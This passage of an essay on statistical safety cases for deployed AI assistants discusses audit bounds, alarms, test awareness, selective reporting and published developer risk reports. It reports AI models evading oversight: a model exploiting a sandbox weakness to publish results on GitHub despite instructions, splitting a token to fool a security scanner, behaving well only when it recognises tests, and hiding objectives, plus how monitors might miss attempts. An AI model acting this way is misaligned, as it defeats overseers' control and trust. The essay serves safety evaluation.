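The October claim covers only October, but the decision to keep the assistant in service depends on how it behaves in November. A margin can cover part of this gap. When Williams and colleagues switched between two models' traffic, the rate of each kind of misbehaviour changed by at most a factor of about 2.5. If the developer can argue that November will differ from October by no more than that, an October bound of 0.4 per 1,000 is low enough. Establishing that bound takes about 7,500 interactions, all labelled and with no failures, which is 2.5 times as many as the limit itself requires.

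An alarm limits the damage if the safety argument is wrong. The e-detector described earlier detects a rise to 3 failures per 1,000 after an average of about 11,000 labelled interactions, by which time about 33 users have received a harmful answer. If reviewers label 1% of the traffic, about 3,300 users will have received one. The safety case therefore also needs evidence that someone will read the alarm and can withdraw the assistant.

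Applying the result to a different kind of traffic is harder, because the average failure rate can be low even when a small group of chats fails often. Suppose 1,000 of the million October chats were about medication doses. Even if reviewers read all 1,000 and found no failures, the bound for those chats would be 3 per 1,000. A hospital that wants to use the assistant for such questions needs a separate count of failures in those chats, or tests on its own requests. A use that did not occur in October, such as letting the assistant run code, needs new evidence.

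A labelled failure also differs from harm. In its July 2026 account of a long-running internal model, OpenAI describes a case in which the model was told to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted environment it ran in) and published the results on GitHub. This was a serious breach, but the visible consequence was that other people reused its training method. In another case, the model split an access token into two pieces so a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI warns that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a reviewer who labelled single actions might have recorded no failure.

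Reviewers can reduce this problem by labelling whole tasks. To connect the labels to harm, the developer needs evidence from outside the log, such as incident reports, follow-up with affected users, or experts' judgements of what someone could do with a given answer.

A bound on all harmful answers also covers the gravest ones, but only loosely. A rate of 0.81 per 1,000 would allow 810 catastrophic answers in a million. A tighter bound on catastrophic answers requires other evidence. The developer might show that the model fails at the necessary milestones or that a separate safeguard blocks the dangerous outputs. If the developer argues from a stable ratio between minor and grave failures, it needs data on that ratio, which may change as the model becomes more capable.

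### Models that recognise tests

A model that behaves better when it believes it is being tested can make evaluations worthless, but it has much less influence over the result of a random audit of real traffic. Suppose the model gives harmful answers in 1% of ordinary interactions but in none that it recognises as tests. Pre-release tests that it recognises will find no harmful answers, however many prompts they contain. In a month of a million real interactions, the model will give about 10,000 harmful answers. If the developer seals the log at the end of the month and then draws 1% of it at random, the reviewers can expect to receive about 100 of them.

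The model can't choose to behave well only in audited conversations, because they are drawn after it answers. An audit bound on past average risk therefore requires no assumption about the model's motives, but it does require a complete log and a draw that nothing in the conversation reveals. If audited conversations carry a marker that the model can see, or run more slowly, the model could behave well only in those.

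Reviewers must also be able to recognise the failures. Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines, includes processes inside the model that influence its output even when the output looks harmless. Reviewers can't count these by reading transcripts. An agent that deliberately puts too little effort into safety research, or hides a flaw in a large program, might also get past most reviewers. If reviewers catch only 10% of such failures, a 1% audit of a million interactions that finds none allows for up to 3,000 of them instead of 300. The developer can measure the share that reviewers catch by planting flaws of the same kind in the audit sample.

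No audit bounds the risk that a model's behaviour will change later. A model waiting for a particular opportunity to misbehave has a perfect record until the opportunity comes. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concedes that a misaligned model could decide it can't risk being caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after release, in which case good behaviour in high-stakes use would not be sufficient evidence. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for current models, because it would expect earlier failures to have revealed the risk.

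The missing evidence here is about what the model can hide. Anthropic cites experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned. In one, the model readily confessed its hidden objective until the researchers gave it further intensive training not to. This suggests that small changes in training do not easily produce concealment, although most of the models tested were weaker than Opus 4.6.

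The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) starts from the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight without detection. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of that section, calls this the most important claim, since many later steps treat the absence of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none. Mowshowitz objects that the evidence for the claim comes from evaluations, which a model with these capabilities might recognise. The objection is sound, but it applies only to evidence of that kind. Evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as measurements of its internal processing, would carry more weight, as would tests of whether its behaviour changes as a scenario becomes more realistic.

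Test awareness can also cause harm directly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins that Anthropic found in its security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that allows itself to do more when it believes it is in a simulation is dangerous whenever that belief is wrong. A claim based only on users' traffic would omit such events, so the safety case should either count evaluation traffic or state that it excludes it.

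### Developers who choose what to submit

A developer can report every figure accurately and still mislead by choosing which results to submit, as in the earlier example of one clean record among ten versions. Choosing which assistants to test does not cause this problem, because each unsafe assistant still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But that choice affects how many certified assistants are unsafe, as in the example with 100 developers.

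*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) analyses this as a game between a regulator and a drug company that may know its drug doesn't work. The same reasoning applies to the assistant. Suppose a count costs $1 million and approval is worth $100 million. A developer whose assistant is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of approval, worth $5 million on average. Applying therefore earns an average profit of $4 million, so a 5% error rate attracts unsafe applicants. At an error rate of 1%, the average profit falls to zero, and the shortest clean run rises from 2,995 interactions to 4,603.

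This solution requires the regulator to know what approval is worth. Bates and colleagues avoid this requirement by making the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. They prove that a scheme prevents applicants from profiting on average from an ineffective drug exactly when its payments, divided by the entry fee, are e-values. For the assistant, a regulator could charge $1 million per count and cap the value of the licence at $1 million times the final e-value, for instance by limiting the traffic the assistant may serve. An e-value of 20 would permit a licence worth up to $20 million. If the assistant's risk is never below the limit, the expected e-value is at most 1, so the developer can't expect to recover more than the fee.

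Submitting the best of five counts doesn't help the developer if each count incurs the fee. The best e-value can't exceed the sum of all five, which averages at most 5, and the developer has paid five fees. But the scheme fails if the developer can run counts in private and register only the one that went well. The developer must therefore register each count before its first interaction, and this is useful even when there is no fee.

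### What developers and their reviewers claim in practice

The safety reports that developers published in 2026 rely on deployment evidence but state their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk of sabotage by its models as "very low but not negligible", and gives similar ratings for automated research and for chemical and biological weapons. The report gives no error rate for these ratings.

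The deployment evidence about sabotage is that people had used earlier models widely, including for high-stakes work, without the warning signs Anthropic would expect from a model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic states that this argument can't show in advance that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires a predecessor that had similar training and is not dramatically less capable.

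METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report and agreed with the rating. It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR thought the model's awareness of being evaluated might also have weakened that assessment. It added that weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident. How much evidence those weeks provide depends on how a dangerous model would have behaved during them. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a visible incident in that time and a safe model had none, the absence of an incident halves the odds that the model is dangerous. The absence is almost no evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have waited for months before acting.

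In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, it still thought its arguments probably supported "very low", but changed the rating to reflect uncertainty after the incidents in its security tests. It also raised its February rating, which had overlooked its unfiltered contractor platforms, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic deserves credit for these corrections, but they also show a weakness of verbal ratings, because a reader can't work out how many incidents should turn "very low" into "low".

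Part of the August argument could be put in numbers. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it, a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would probably need several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors, and Anthropic would probably detect at least one. Suppose the monitors recognise every attempt they sample, and sample each one independently. The chance that ten attempts all go undetected is then 6% at the 25% sampling rate reported for coding agents' consequential actions, and 98% at the 0.2% rate for other internal traffic involving tools. Even at the higher rate, a single attempt has a 75% chance of going undetected. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its *2025 pilot risk report* that its evidence gave less reassurance about one-off actions than about plans that require long, reliable execution.

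Mowshowitz adds that an early attempt might look like the minor misbehaviour that staff already tolerate, in which case sampling it would not be enough. He also notes that Anthropic did not notice its models' unintended internet access until it searched old transcripts. This is a fair reason to ask for a measured detection rate.

OpenAI's July account is the most direct use of deployment data. The company paused its long-running model after failures that its evaluations had missed, then replayed a small set of the original cases with new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. It gives neither a detection rate nor the number of sessions, so a reader can't calculate a bound. With 2,000 sessions and a monitor that caught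 at least 80% of serious circumventions, detecting none would bound their average rate at 1.9 per 1,000 sessions.

The 80% figure can't come from the replayed cases. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. The developers also built the safeguards in response to these failures, so the safeguards probably perform better on them than they would on new ones.

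Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored internal use, after a new 24-hour review. The institute concludes that staged deployment and live monitoring should become more central than pre-release tests. Both cases support this conclusion and show that the definition of a failure may have to expand while failures are being counted.

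Some conclusions in these reports rest on little deployment evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence, and the shared answer could still be wrong.

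A review's value depends partly on what the reviewer may see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto creates the same problem as selective submission, because readers would not have seen a review that Anthropic blocked.

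Anthropic provided extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

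### Confidence in the whole argument

A bound is one component of a safety case, and doubts about the other components also reduce confidence in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that a model can't give significant help to cyberattackers. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needed about 99.3% confidence, because 0.993^7 is about 0.95.

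Confidence in this calculation is a degree of belief, so the statistical 95% can't go directly into it. If an assessor still chose to treat the bound as a component with 5% doubt, it would leave none of the allowance for the other six. Raising the bound's confidence to 99.3% takes 4,960 clean interactions instead of 2,995, a small increase for a popular assistant. Raising confidence that next month's users will resemble last month's is much harder, and a larger log from last month helps little.

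Barrett and colleagues also distinguish the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for that claim. A developer can claim that a system poses no risk, which is hard to support, or make the weaker claim that the chance of a specified loss is below a specified figure, which is easier to defend. They cite the originators of their method, who advise developers to put any probability they want to argue for inside the claim. The assistant's claim does this with its limit of 1 in 1,000.

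They found it difficult to put credible numbers on the components. One of their suggestions is to have several language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the others'. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce but doesn't make them accurate, and models with similar training may well make the same errors. The requirement of 99.3% assumes that the argument is a chain of independent claims. Two independent arguments for the same conclusion, each with 90% confidence, would together give 99%, but an audit and a red team that both depend on one automatic judge are not independent.

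Feakins and colleagues criticise the same cyber argument on different grounds. It claims that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, among other things, and the evidence sits directly beneath that claim with no argument for why it is enough. A developer who puts a 95% bound directly beneath the words "the assistant is safe" makes the same mistake by leaving out the argument, which consists of the four steps discussed above.

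They support their broader objection to justifications at release with the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Tests are only one part of the case for an engine's safety. A partial reply is that engineers understand an engine's components far better than anyone understands what training has produced in a language model, so a safety case for the model has to rely more on observed behaviour. Testing is therefore more necessary for language models, but it still isn't sufficient. Records of how the developer filtered training data or responded to earlier failures would strengthen the parts of the argument that the statistics don't cover.

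Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. They connect this to an objection from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. A dated claim with a registered plan offers some protection against paper safety, because it can fail. In the first example above, the assistant failed to meet its limit once the developer counted the reviewers' errors, and an honest safety case would have to report that.

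### A reviewer's checklist

- Recompute the bound from the counts, the audit probabilities and the division of the permitted error, and check that the plan is older than the data.
- Compare the size of the log with an independent count of requests.
- Find out who drew the audit sample and when, and whether the model could have known which interactions they would draw.
- Ask for every count, version, period and category of harm that the developer examined, including the abandoned ones.
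- Check that the sensitivity figure covers the whole labelling process and the kinds of failure that matter most.
- Identify the separate evidence for each step from past to future, to other uses, to real harm and to rare catastrophes.
- Reject any sentence that presents the 95% as the probability that the system is safe.
- Establish which date, update or alarm ends the claim, and who can then withdraw the system.
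- Ask what the developer was able to withhold from the reviewers or remove from their report.
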